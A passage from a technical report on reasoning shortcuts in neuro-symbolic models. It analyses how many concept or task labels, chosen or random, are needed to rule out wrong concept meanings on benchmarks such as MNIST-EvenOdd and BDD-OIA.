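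If the developer knows which output reads which bit, only four possible sets of flips remain, and any one fully labelled example shows which outputs are flipped.

A single network that reads the three bits one at a time must flip all of them or none, and flipping all three would reverse the parity. The task labels alone therefore settle what the network's concepts mean. Marconato and colleagues use this argument to explain why shortcuts disappeared from their parity experiment when they restricted the extractor. The argument requires both that the bits are read separately and that they share one network. With a separate network for each bit, three shortcuts would remain.

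Sharing a network sometimes helps less. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the example of the parity of two bits. An unrestricted extractor has 2² × 2² = 16 candidates, and a shared network still has two, because flipping both bits preserves the parity. One fully labelled example would rule out the flip.

The overview also gives a general test, due to Wang and colleagues (2023), for a network that reads k inputs of the same kind. A task passes if no two combinations in which all k inputs have the same value lead to the same answer. A low enough error on the answers then guarantees a low error on the concepts. If the task fails, a model can get every answer right and every concept wrong. Parity passes with three bits, because 000 and 111 have different parities, but fails with two, because 00 and 11 are both even. Adding two digits also passes, because each double, from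 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, has a different total. The guarantee weakens as k grows, because the bound on the concept error is proportional to the kth root of the error on the answers. With two digits, an error of 1 in 10,000 on the sums guarantees only that the concept error is at most around 1 in 100, up to a constant factor.

How much a label settles therefore depends on the extractor. Suppose an annotator labels only 000. In each of the first four rows of the table, this divides the number of candidates by four, because the extractor could have sent 000 to any of the four vectors with parity 0. The unrestricted extractor goes from 65,536 candidates to 16,384 and could still send 100 to any of four vectors. The extractor with a known order goes from 4 candidates to 1, which also settles where it sends 100. With 20 bits, the unrestricted extractor would need a label for each of 1,048,576 combinations,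 and the one with a known order would still need only one labelled example (own arithmetic).

### Two labelled digits in theory and in practice

Marconato and colleagues tested concept labels on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit task in which a shared network isn't enough. The training data contains only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits, and no doubles. The sums are

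0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 for even digits, and

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12 for odd digits.

Every model in the experiment read the digits separately. If a model reads 4 as *a*, the sums force it to read 6 as 10 − *a*, 8 as 12 − *a*, 0 as *a* − 4 and 2 as *a* − 2. All five values lie between 0 and 9 only if *a* is between 4 and 9, so there are six possibilities. The odd digits also have six, and because no training pair mixes even and odd digits, there are 6 × 6 = 36 candidates in total (own arithmetic). The paper gives 7 × 7, which appears to be a slip. Takemura and colleagues count 35 shortcuts, which also makes 36 once the intended meaning is included.

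In theory, labelling two digits removes all 35 shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues chose 4 and 9. Once the model reads 4 correctly, the sums 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 settle 6 and 8, which then settle 0 and 2. The label on 9 settles the odd digits in the same way. If the model also had to reconstruct its input perfectly, one labelled digit would be enough, because the only one-to-one shortcut swaps the even and odd digits and gets all ten wrong (own arithmetic).

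The trained models did not behave this way. The table shows their F1 scores on the concepts, averaged over ten runs. The entropy term is a penalty that encourages a model to use all ten digit values about equally often.

| Added to the task labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
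| Concept labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With concept labels alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks still misread nearly every digit. They must have misread even the labelled digits, 4 and 9, since getting two digits out of ten right would have given them a much higher average. The Semantic Loss scored 21.5, close to what a model would score if it had learned only those two digits.

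These results don't contradict the count, which describes models that fit both kinds of label perfectly. Training can produce a model that fits the task labels well but fits the concept labels poorly. The Logic Tensor Networks had an F1 score of 98.1 on the sums while getting almost all the digits wrong. One likely reason is that Marconato and colleagues followed common practice and chose training settings by how well the models predicted the sums, not by how well they fitted the concept labels.

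The entropy term made the biggest difference for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but only in combination with labels. Without labels, the best result for any method was 53.9, for Logic Tensor Networks with the entropy term. The Semantic Loss improved more with reconstruction, and adding the entropy term to that combination lowered its score. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the Semantic Loss behaves differently because it predicts the sum with a separate neural layer, which gives it more freedom than the other two methods.

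A second task can sometimes replace a concept label. In another experiment from the same paper, the models saw only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums fit both the correct meaning and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. A label on any of the four digits would decide between them, and so would the product of 1 and 3, which is 3 under the correct meaning and 0 under the other. Models trained on sums alone had concept scores of 0.0 with all three methods, while models trained on sums and products scored between 98.3 and 99.8. These results matched the theory much more closely than those of the previous experiment, perhaps because every training pair had a product label, while the concept labels in the previous experiment covered only two digits.

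### Labels on real driving scenes

For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues count 7 combinations of the relevant concepts that let the car move forward and 280 that make it stop. These alone allow 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ candidates, a number with nearly 700 digits, and an unrestricted extractor would need labels for all 287 combinations (own arithmetic). For the full set of concepts, Xu counts 812,250 combinations that lead only to "stop". That is about 50 times the number of training images, so even a fully annotated dataset could not cover them all.

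The dataset has concept labels for all of its roughly 16,000 training images, and Marconato and colleagues used them to see how much labels help in practice. The scores below are again F1 averages over ten runs.

| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, task labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
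| Extractor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The better concepts came with a drop of about three points on the actions. The last row helps explain why the concept score stopped near 60. That extractor learned from concept labels alone, so its training did not reward shortcuts, yet it did no better on the concepts than the model trained on both kinds of label. Most of the remaining error therefore probably comes from the difficulty of recognising the concepts or from the annotations, not from the traffic rules.

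The labels also reduced the number of different scenes that the model mapped to the same concept vector. The exception was turning left, where annotators had often marked the concepts that permit the turn as absent when they were present.

### The worst case and the way around it

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues repeats the pessimistic conclusion of the early count. It describes concept labels as the most direct remedy for shortcuts, but says that in the worst case annotators would have to label every possible combination of concepts. Otherwise, a flexible enough extractor could fit all the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. The overview's comparison of remedies lists concept labels as preventing all shortcuts on the digit tasks and on the Kandinsky and CLEVR benchmarks of simple shapes and objects, but as failing on BDD-OIA.

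This worst case assumes an extractor that learns nothing about one combination from another. Ordinary networks often generalise between similar images, so they may need fewer labels than the formulas suggest, but the formulas don't guarantee it. A restriction built into the extractor can guarantee that fewer labels are enough, so the overview recommends processing the parts of an input separately where possible. A label on a digit in one pair then also applies to that digit in every other pair.

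In a street scene, someone first has to draw boxes around the objects or run a separate model to detect them. Hand-drawn boxes are rarely available, and a detection model makes mistakes that end up in the concept extractor's training data.

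## How many labels are needed when the learner chooses them

So far the labels have been given in advance. A learner that keeps track of which candidate meanings are still possible can instead request a label on which those meanings disagree. Takemura and colleagues work out how many of these requests, called label queries, are needed to find the intended meaning when the candidates are one-to-one mappings.

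In each query, the learner picks one network output, say n₀, and receives its true value φ*(n₀). In a digit task, this means asking which digit is shown in all the images that the network groups together, so one answer names the whole group. The counts below therefore assume that the grouping is already right, with every image of a 4 in one group and nothing else in it. If the network puts some of the 4s among the 9s, no single name fits that group, and more queries of this kind won't help.

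This assumption means far fewer labels are needed. Once the ten digits are correctly grouped, they need at most nine names for any task, while the unrestricted extractor in the previous section needed full labels for 98 of the 100 digit pairs. Training must also make the network use the names, and it failed to do this when DeepProbLog had concept labels for 4 and 9.

### A lower and an upper bound

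Suppose a task has k shortcuts, and so k + 1 candidate meanings, and each output can take r values. Takemura and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least

⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each query has r possible answers, so q queries can produce at most r^q different sequences of answers. If two candidates would produce the same sequence, the learner can't tell which of them is correct. Telling all the candidates apart therefore requires r^q ≥ k + 1, even if the learner chooses each query in light of the earlier answers. The bound describes the worst case. The search can end sooner if, for instance, only one candidate gives n₀ the value 0 and the answer happens to be 0.

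For the upper bound, let Δ be the set of outputs on which at least two candidates disagree. Querying every output in Δ is enough, because any candidate that survives matches the intended meaning on Δ, and all the candidates, including the intended meaning, agree on the other outputs.

The learner never needs more than |Δ| − 1 queries, a bound the paper omits (own derivation). All the candidates give the same values to the outputs outside Δ. Since each candidate uses every value exactly once, they all assign the same remaining values to the outputs in Δ, though in different orders. Once the learner has queried all but one of these outputs, the last one must take the value left over.

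The one-to-one condition also tightens the lower bound. No two queries can return the same value, so q queries can produce at most r × (r − 1) × … × (r − q + 1) sequences of answers. If the task labels rule out none of the 10! = 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings for ten digits, the published bounds put the number of queries between 7 and 10, while the tightened bounds both give 9 (own arithmetic).

### The four-output example

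The four-output task from earlier, in which n₀ and n₃ add up to 3 and so do n₁ and n₂, has eight candidates and four values, so the lower bound is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2 queries. Two are enough. The answer φ*(n₀) = 0 leaves two candidates, and a query about n₁ decides between them.

A learner that used its second query on n₃, whose value it could already work out, would need a third query. Three known values always determine the fourth, so a fourth query is never necessary, although Takemura and colleagues mention adversarial cases that would require all four.

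Takemura and colleagues make another mistake in their introduction, where they write that adding the constraint φ(n₁) = 1 reduces the eight mappings to four. It leaves only two, (0, 1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2, 0), as they show in an appendix to the extended version. Four would be correct if outputs could share values, but the task would then start with 16 candidates (own arithmetic).

### Symmetry and the exact number of queries

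When symmetry accounts for all the ambiguity, group theory gives the exact number of queries. A base of a permutation group is a set of points that only the identity permutation leaves entirely in place. *On Cameron's Greedy Conjecture* (2025) gives this standard definition and calls the number of points in the smallest base the "base size". Takemura and colleagues don't connect bases with label queries, so the argument below is this report's own.

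Suppose the candidates form a single orbit, so that each can be written as σ∘φ* for some symmetry σ, where φ* is the intended meaning. If a query about output n returns the value s, the candidate σ∘φ* remains only if it also gives n the value s, so σ(s) must equal s. After several queries, the remaining candidates are those whose symmetries fix every returned value. The intended meaning is the only one left exactly when the returned values form a base, so the number of queries needed is the base size.

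The learner has to choose outputs before it knows their values, but this doesn't require extra queries. It can take any candidate φ and pick outputs whose values under φ form a smallest base. If the true meaning is τ∘φ, where τ is a symmetry, the answers are τ applied to those values, and they also form a smallest base because a symmetry maps every base to a base of the same size.

The table compares the base size with the published bounds in four cases (own arithmetic).

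| Symmetries | Candidates | Lower bound | Queries needed | Outputs in Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations of three values | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four-output task | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Separate swaps in ten pairs of values | 1,024 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| All permutations of ten values | 3,628,800 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

For rotations, any single value is a base. In the four-output task, 0 and 1 form a base, but 0 and 3 don't, since swapping 1 and 2 leaves 0 and 3 in place. When every permutation is a symmetry, the base size is r − 1, because any two values the learner hasn't seen could still be swapped.

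The lower bound can be far below the number of queries needed. Suppose a task has 20 outputs that form ten pairs, and its constraints never distinguish between the two members of a pair. This leaves 1,024 candidates, and three queries have more than enough possible answers to tell them apart. But an answer about one pair gives no information about the other nine, so the learner needs ten queries, one for each pair.

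Group theorists use the same lower bound. With a single orbit there are as many candidates as symmetries, so log_r(k + 1) equals log |G| / log r, where |G| is the size of the group. *A proof of Pyber's base size conjecture* (2016) shows that for primitive groups, a large class, the base size is less than 45 times this quantity plus a constant. A primitive group can move any point to any other and doesn't preserve any division of the points into blocks. The ten pairs are such a division, so the result doesn't cover them. A factor of 45 is also too loose to help with ten digits.

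If the candidates form several orbits, the base size is only the minimum number of queries. The learner has to single out the intended meaning within its orbit, and it may need further queries to rule out the others. In the earlier example with the single constraint φ(n₁) = φ(n₀) + 1, the only symmetry is the identity, so the base size is 0, but the learner needs one query to decide between the two candidates.

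### Planning labels with greedy repair

A developer who has written down the intended meaning can plan the labels before training. Takemura and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called greedy repair. A solver searches for a shortcut. If it finds one, the algorithm picks an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended meaning, fixes that output to its intended value, and searches again. It stops when the solver finds no more shortcuts.

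Each round removes at least the shortcut the solver has just found and never removes the intended meaning, so k rounds are always enough. The number of outputs often gives a much lower limit. Any surviving shortcut must agree with the intended meaning on every output fixed so far, so each round fixes a new output (own derivation).

Greedy repair can use more labels than necessary. Suppose a four-output task has three shortcuts, which swap 0 with 1, 0 with 2 and 0 with 3. Fixing n₀ removes all of them. But the algorithm may fix n₁ to remove the first shortcut, n₂ to remove the second and n₃ to remove the third, which takes three labels instead of one (own example).

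Finding the smallest set of labels is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Takemura and colleagues prove this for a developer who chooses from a fixed list of constraints, each of which may fix several outputs at once. Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. Each item becomes an output, and each set becomes a constraint that fixes the outputs for its items. The task has no other constraints, so any output the developer leaves unfixed can take any value. To remove every shortcut, the developer must therefore choose constraints that together fix every output.

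In that construction, labels on single outputs would be trivial to plan, because the developer would need all of them. In other tasks, planning them can be hard. If every shortcut swaps two values, the swaps can be drawn as lines in a graph whose points are the outputs. A set of labels removes all the shortcuts if every line has a labelled point on at least one end. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard (own derivation).

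The problem remains hard when all the shortcuts come from symmetry, because finding the base size of a permutation group is NP-hard, a proof *On Cameron's Greedy Conjecture* credits to Blaha. *The Parameterized Complexity of some Permutation Group Problems* (2013) describes the task when every permutation in the group is listed, which is to choose as few points as possible so that each permutation except the identity moves at least one of them. A developer with a list of shortcuts has much the same task, which is to choose as few outputs as possible so that each shortcut gets at least one of them wrong.

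### Greedy repair on the benchmarks

Takemura and colleagues tested greedy repair and a random version of it on the eight benchmark tasks. They let outputs share values and stopped each run after 100 rounds. The table gives the average number of labels added.

| Task | Outputs | Greedy repair | Random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
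| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

The digit results agree with the candidates listed earlier. In MNIST-Half, n₂ has a different value in each of the three candidates, so one label on n₂ is enough to identify the correct one. MNIST-EvenOdd again needs two labels.

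On BDD-OIA, greedy repair labelled every output, so the traffic rules didn't reduce the number of labels. The set-up may exaggerate the difficulty, because the constraints came from only eight synthetic scenes and greedy repair doesn't look for the smallest set of labels.

The one-to-one condition would help with the two tasks built from simple objects. The reduced Kandinsky task has 3,456 candidates and CLE4EVR has 5,760, so by our own arithmetic the tightened bounds give five to seven queries for each.

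The failures are harder to explain. Each round of greedy repair fixes a new output, so the published algorithm should need at most 21 labels on SDD-OIA and 8 on CLE4EVR, however weak the constraints are. Both numbers are well below the limit of 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak constraints, which cause each label to remove too few mappings, and they consider this consistent with the NP-hardness of minimal repair. But NP-hardness concerns finding the smallest set of labels, and greedy repair only has to find some set that works. The cause may be a detail of the encoding or the solver settings that the paper doesn't describe.

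### Asking where the candidates disagree most

Greedy repair deals with one shortcut at a time and requires the developer to know the intended meaning already, whereas uncertainty sampling needs only a list of the candidates. For each output, the learner counts how many different values the remaining candidates give it. It queries the output with the highest count, discards every candidate that doesn't match the answer, and counts again. In the example where 0 can swap with 1, 2 or 3, the candidates give n₀ four different values and each other output only two, so the learner queries n₀ first and finishes after that one query.

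Takemura and colleagues prove that uncertainty sampling takes at most k queries and at most |Δ| queries, and the elimination argument lowers the second limit to |Δ| − 1. The proof assumes a complete list of candidates. If a solver supplies only a partial list, such as the first 100 mappings it finds, the learner may stop too early, because candidates missing from the list could still disagree. Running the solver once more at the end to search for any remaining shortcut would catch this.

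Counting values can also lead to a poor choice, because the count ignores how many candidates share each value. Suppose ten candidates remain. Eight of them give n₀ the same value and the other two each give it a value of their own, while n₁ splits the candidates five and five. The rule selects n₀ because it takes three values and n₁ takes only two. But if all ten candidates are equally likely to be correct, there is an 80% chance that the answer for n₀ will leave eight of them, whereas a query about n₁ would always leave five (own example).

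This problem doesn't arise when the candidates form a single orbit, because each possible output value then occurs equally often. Uncertainty sampling is then the same as the standard greedy method for finding a base, which repeatedly picks a point that the remaining symmetries can move to the largest number of places (own derivation). *A proof of Pyber's base size conjecture* reports Blaha's proof that this method finds a base of size O(b log log r), where b is the size of the smallest base and r is the number of points. Because log log r grows so slowly, greedy querying is, up to a constant, close to the best possible for any realistic number of values.

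The extended version of the paper by Takemura and colleagues also suggests choosing the output and value that together would eliminate the most candidates. Taken literally, this rule favours values that no remaining candidate allows, since they would eliminate every candidate, and it could make the learner repeat a question. A safer rule is to find each output's most common value among the remaining candidates and query the output whose most common value is shared by the fewest candidates (own suggestion).

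### Using a trained model's uncertainty

A large task has too many candidates to list, so the learner has to estimate its uncertainty from trained networks. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single network does this poorly. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog predicted at least 90% of the sums correctly but only about 43% of the digits. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits. The model was therefore very confident about digits it mostly got wrong, and this could not be detected from its confidence in the sums.

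BEARS replaces the single extractor with several, called an ensemble, and averages their predictions. It trains the extractors one after another. Each has to fit the task labels, but the training objective also rewards it for assigning concept probabilities that differ from those of earlier extractors, and for being less certain of its own concepts. If the extractors learn different shortcuts, the average is uncertain about the concepts on which they disagree and stays confident about the rest.

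Suppose an ensemble for the driving task contains one correct and one swapped extractor. For a red light on an empty road, they output (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is evenly split. When both hazards are present, both output (1, 1), so the average is certain. A learner that asks about the most uncertain scene will choose one with a single hazard, whose label can distinguish the two extractors (own example). As the previous section explained, a single DeepProbLog extractor can't represent this even split without lowering the probability of "stop".

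BEARS reduced the calibration error for the digits in MNIST-Half from 0.69 to 0.37 for DeepProbLog, with similar improvements for the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The ensemble was uncertain about every digit except 0. Marconato and colleagues regard 0 as the only digit that the training sums determine, although the sums that Takemura and colleagues list for this task also determine 1. On BDD-OIA, which consists of real driving scenes, BEARS reduced the error across all the concepts from 0.84 to 0.58, but the model was still far too confident.

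Marconato and colleagues propose two ways for the learner to choose labels using the ensemble's uncertainty. One is to label every concept in the example with the highest entropy over its concepts, where entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. The other is to label only the most uncertain concept in an example. To test label selection on the Kandinsky benchmark, they first trained DeepProbLog on ten examples of red squares, then let it select more objects for labelling based on their concept uncertainty.

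With BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 queries. Without it, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, and choosing objects by the model's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. All the models predicted the task labels accurately throughout.

Fifty queries is still far more than the theory of whole-class queries suggests. Takemura and colleagues describe the Kandinsky concepts as having three values each, so there are three shapes and three colours. If the network had already grouped both correctly, labelling two objects that differed in shape and colour would identify two shapes and two colours, and the third of each would follow by elimination (own arithmetic). The queries in the experiment were about individual objects, so the labels also had to teach the network to recognise shapes and colours.

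The results for label selection come from one synthetic benchmark, and the method's training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors. Marconato and colleagues found that five to ten extractors were enough to improve calibration considerably, but in theory an ensemble may need as many extractors as there are candidate meanings to represent all the ambiguity. If every extractor in a small ensemble learns the same wrong meaning for a concept, the ensemble will show little uncertainty about it, so the learner won't be prompted to request a label. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues includes diffusion models as another way to represent uncertainty about concepts, but it still describes preventing shortcuts without significant annotation effort as an open problem.

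## How many labels are needed when examples are drawn at random

To choose useful examples to label, a learner needs a list of candidate meanings, or at least an ensemble that approximates one. Many developers have neither and send annotators a random sample of the training data. Labeling a random example rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut gets that example wrong, so the number of labels needed depends on how common such examples are.

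### The basic bound

Suppose the task labels leave k shortcuts, and each gives wrong concepts on at least a fraction ρ of the examples that annotators might draw. They draw n examples independently and label every concept in them without mistakes. A given shortcut survives only if all n examples miss the part of the data where it is wrong. The probability of that is at most (1 − ρ)^n, which is no more than e^(−ρn). The chance that any of the k shortcuts survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, k × e^(−ρn). This sum is no larger than a chosen failure probability δ if

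n ≥ ln(k/δ) / ρ.

With that many labels, a model that fits them all has the intended meaning with probability at least 1 − δ (own derivation, using a standard argument from learning theory).

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts because one label can remove many shortcuts at once. Each label leaves, on average, at most a fraction 1 − ρ of the remaining shortcuts. With ρ = 0.01, about 69 labels halve the list, whether it started with ten shortcuts or ten million. The number of labels also grows in proportion to 1/ρ because annotators must draw 1/ρ examples, on average, to find an informative one.

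For one shortcut with ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives 300 labels. A thousand such shortcuts raise it to 991, but a single shortcut with ρ = 0.00001 raises it to about 300,000 (own arithmetic). A better training method can't remove the dependence on ρ, because if none of the labelled examples distinguishes a shortcut from the truth, the labels fit both equally well.

The dependence on k is often too pessimistic, because many shortcuts misread the same inputs. An unrestricted extractor that learns from the sums of two digits has about 5 × 10⁷⁸ candidate meanings, and some shortcuts misread only one of the 100 digit pairs. If all pairs are equally common, the bound gives about 18,400 labels for 95% confidence. But every shortcut misreads at least one of the 98 pairs that share their sum with another pair, so labeling each of those once is enough. Bounding the chance that any of these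 98 pairs goes unlabeled, instead of the chance that any shortcut survives, gives about 760 labels (own arithmetic).

### Ten digits and a rare street scene

Suppose a network has already grouped images of the ten digits correctly, but the task labels say nothing about which group is which. A learner that chooses its labels then needs nine. If annotators label random images and all digits are equally common, the first image always gives a new name, the second does so with probability 9/10, and so on. The average number needed to see nine different digits is

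10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/2 ≈ 19.3.

The later names require most of the images. Once eight digits have names, annotators need five more images on average to find one of the remaining two.

The table adds two examples from earlier sections. MNIST-EvenOdd needs a label on any even digit and another on any odd digit. The driving example uses the extractor with one output per hazard, in unknown order. It needs a label on a scene with exactly one of the two hazards, and the table assumes that 1% of scenes are like this. All the arithmetic is this report's own.

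| Task | Chosen labels | Random labels, average | Random labels, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ten digits | 9 | 19.3 | 31 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Red light and pedestrian | 1 | 100 | 299 |

The driving task has only one shortcut in this version, yet it needs by far the most random labels because only 1% of scenes are informative. The chance that n labels all miss those scenes is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If red lights and pedestrians always appeared together, no scene would be informative (ρ = 0) and no number of labels would be enough.

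Task labels can reduce the number of concept labels needed. Scenes where the car should go contain neither hazard, so annotators can skip them. If 10% of all scenes call for a stop and annotators draw only from those, an informative scene turns up once in ten draws instead of once in a hundred. They need 29 labels to be 95% confident of drawing at least one informative scene (own arithmetic).

A developer could also accept concepts that are right most of the time. To limit the concept error to a fraction ε, the labels need to remove only the shortcuts that are wrong on more than ε of the data, so ε can replace ρ in the bound. But the swapped extractor in this example is wrong on 1% of scenes, so a developer who accepted an error of 1% would have no guarantee against learning it. With that extractor, the ambulance with the new traffic rule would still drive at a pedestrian.

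### When task labels are enough

If the task labels rule out all shortcuts, the developer needs no concept labels. With finite training data, they still have to know how many task labels it takes to rule out the shortcuts.

He and Li answer this for an extractor that gives two inputs the same output exactly when they have the same true concept. They suggest that pre-training can bring a network close to this condition. They also assume that at least one assignment of meanings satisfies all the constraints, that the set B of possible concept sequences is finite, and that each sequence has a probability of at least κ in every draw. When the constraints have a single solution, the concept error is at most ε if the number of task-labelled examples N satisfies

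N > ln(|B|/ε) / κ.

The bound has the same form as the one for concept labels and follows from the same argument. The chance that N draws miss at least one sequence is at most |B| × e^(−κN), and once every sequence has appeared with its answer, only the intended meaning fits (own derivation). For sums of two digits, with all digits equally common, |B| is 100 and κ is 0.01, so the bound falls to ε = 0.05 at about 760 examples. The unrestricted extractor needed about as many random pairs, but annotators had to name both digits in each pair, whereas with He and Li's restriction the sums are enough.

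Far fewer sums can be enough if they happen to be the right ones. In an example from He and Li, 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 identify the digits 0 and 1, and eight more sums of this kind would identify the rest.

When a task has several solutions, no number of task labels can make it learnable, but He and Li also bound the concept error that remains. If the solutions differ on d of the L concept values, a model that fits the task labels has an average error of at most d/L. When the task is addition modulo 9, for example, 0 and 9 are interchangeable, so d/L is 2/10. The bound assumes the values are equally common. If half the images showed a 0 or a 9, a model that swapped them would get half the images wrong (own example).

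A second task can again replace concept labels. Addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4 each leave all ten digits ambiguous, but He and Li show that a model trained on both has only one solution. Combining modulo 2 with modulo 3 settles only the digits 4 and 5, because 0 can still swap with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. Four chosen labels, one for each pair, would settle these swaps, while random labels would take about ten on average (own arithmetic).

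In He and Li's experiments on images of digits and other objects, models learned the concepts well when the solution was unique. When the solutions disagreed widely, concept accuracy stayed low even with more task labels. He and Li leave to future work the case where some examples also have concept labels. The basic bound covers a simple version of that case, in which the training set already contains every concept sequence and k is the number of solutions that remain besides the intended one.

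### One classifier for several inputs

He and Li's bound becomes useless if some concept sequences are extremely rare, because κ is then close to zero. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, avoid κ by relying on independent inputs. They study a single classifier that reads M inputs, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and a known rule that computes the answer from the M values. They assume that some classifier in the available class fits the task perfectly and that the class has a finite Natarajan dimension, a measure of flexibility for classifiers with many possible outputs.

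The rule must pass the test described earlier, that no two combinations of M identical values lead to the same answer. This is necessary because the data might consist of a single repeated image. If the classifier misreads that image and the rule still gives the right answer, the training data can never correct the mistake.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose there are c possible values and the classifier misclassifies a fraction R of inputs. There are c(c − 1) ways to mistake one value for another, so at least one of these mistakes has probability R/(c(c − 1)) or more. Since the M inputs are independent, they all show that mistake with probability at least (R/(c(c − 1)))^M, and the answer is then wrong. A small error rate on the answers therefore forces R to be small too (own derivation).

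The power M makes the guarantee expensive. Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that fits m task-labelled examples perfectly has a concept error below ε if

m ≥ C₀ × (c^(2M−2)/ε^M) × [D ln(6cMD) ln(c^(2M−2)/ε^M) + ln(1/δ)],

where D is the Natarajan dimension and C₀ is a constant that doesn't depend on the task. For two digits and ε = 0.01, the factor c^(2M−2)/ε^M alone is a million.

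Some rules give a much better rate. Suppose there is one input position where changing the value always changes the answer, as in a sum. The classifier then gets the answer wrong whenever it misreads that input and reads the others correctly, which happens with probability R(1 − R)^(M−1). When R is small, this is close to R itself. For rules that also pass the test on identical values, Wang and colleagues show that, for small enough ε, the requirement falls to

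m ≥ C₁ × (1/ε) × [D ln(6cMD) ln(2/ε) + ln(1/δ)],

where C₁ is another constant. In the two-digit example, the leading factor drops from a million to 100. Products don't qualify, because changing one factor has no effect when another is 0.

The parity of two bits shows why sensitivity to a single input isn't enough. If a classifier independently misreads each bit with probability R, the computed parity is wrong when it misreads exactly one bit, which has probability 2R(1 − R). This probability is zero when R = 0, but also when R = 1 and the classifier reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 (own example).

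He and Li object that the condition requires combinations of identical values to be valid inputs, and in practice they often aren't. In MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, the rule is ordinary addition, which passes the test, but the training pairs include no pairs of identical digits, so the two digits are not independent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the 35 shortcuts remain.

Even where the theorem applies, ε is an average over all inputs, so a classifier with an error of 1% could misread every example of a digit that makes up 1% of the data. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies such differences in error rate between classes, which can be large when a model learns only from task labels.

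### Shortcut risk and knowledge complexity

The restrictions above are of little use for street scenes, where it is hard to separate the inputs for each concept. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much the rule narrows down the concepts. For each answer, they count the concept vectors that are incompatible with it, then average this count over the data. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues call this average the knowledge complexity, written here as K. If there are C concept vectors, K is at most C − 1, which it reaches when each answer in the data is compatible with only one vector.

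In the driving task, "stop" rules out one of the four vectors and "go" rules out three. If half the scenes call for a stop, K is 2 out of a possible 3. For the sum of two digits, with all digits equally common, K is 93.3 out of a possible 99 (own arithmetic).

Yang and colleagues define the shortcut risk as the model's loss on the true concepts, averaged over the whole data distribution, minus its loss on the training answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct value. They prove that if K < C − 1 and the extractor can represent any function, some extractor has zero loss on the answers and infinite loss on the concepts.

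The swapped extractor gives the true vector a probability of zero whenever a scene has exactly one hazard. Because −ln 0 is infinite, its shortcut risk would be infinite even if such scenes made up only 1% of the data. The result depends heavily on how unconstrained the extractor is, and it doesn't cover a single classifier that reads each digit separately.

Yang and colleagues also give two upper bounds on the expected shortcut risk for restricted extractors. The first assumes that, for every input, the largest probability the extractor gives to any concept vector is at most η times the smallest. The bound is then

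½ ln(C − K) + ln η + ½ ln C.

The second assumes that pre-training has already limited the probability of every wrong vector to at most τ, and the bound is

½ ln(C − K) + (C − 1)τ² / [2(C − 1)τ² − 4(C − 1)τ + 2].

With N training examples, both bounds gain terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and a term that depends on how flexible the class of extractors is. Adding more task labels therefore does not reduce the rest of either bound.

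The bounds are too loose to show when concept labels become unnecessary. In the driving task with K = 2 and η = 10, the first bound is about 3.3. An extractor that gave all four vectors equal probability would have a concept loss of only 1.4, so the bound doesn't show that the concepts are better than guesses. Even if K were at its maximum and each answer determined the concepts, the bound would still be 3.0 (own arithmetic).

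The second bound is smaller because it assumes that pre-training has already taught the extractor most of what it needs to learn. With τ = 0.1, the three wrong vectors together get at most 0.3 of the probability, which leaves at least 0.7 for the true one. The extractor's most likely vector is therefore right for every input before training on task labels begins. The theorem doesn't cover how many concept labels pre-training would need to achieve this.

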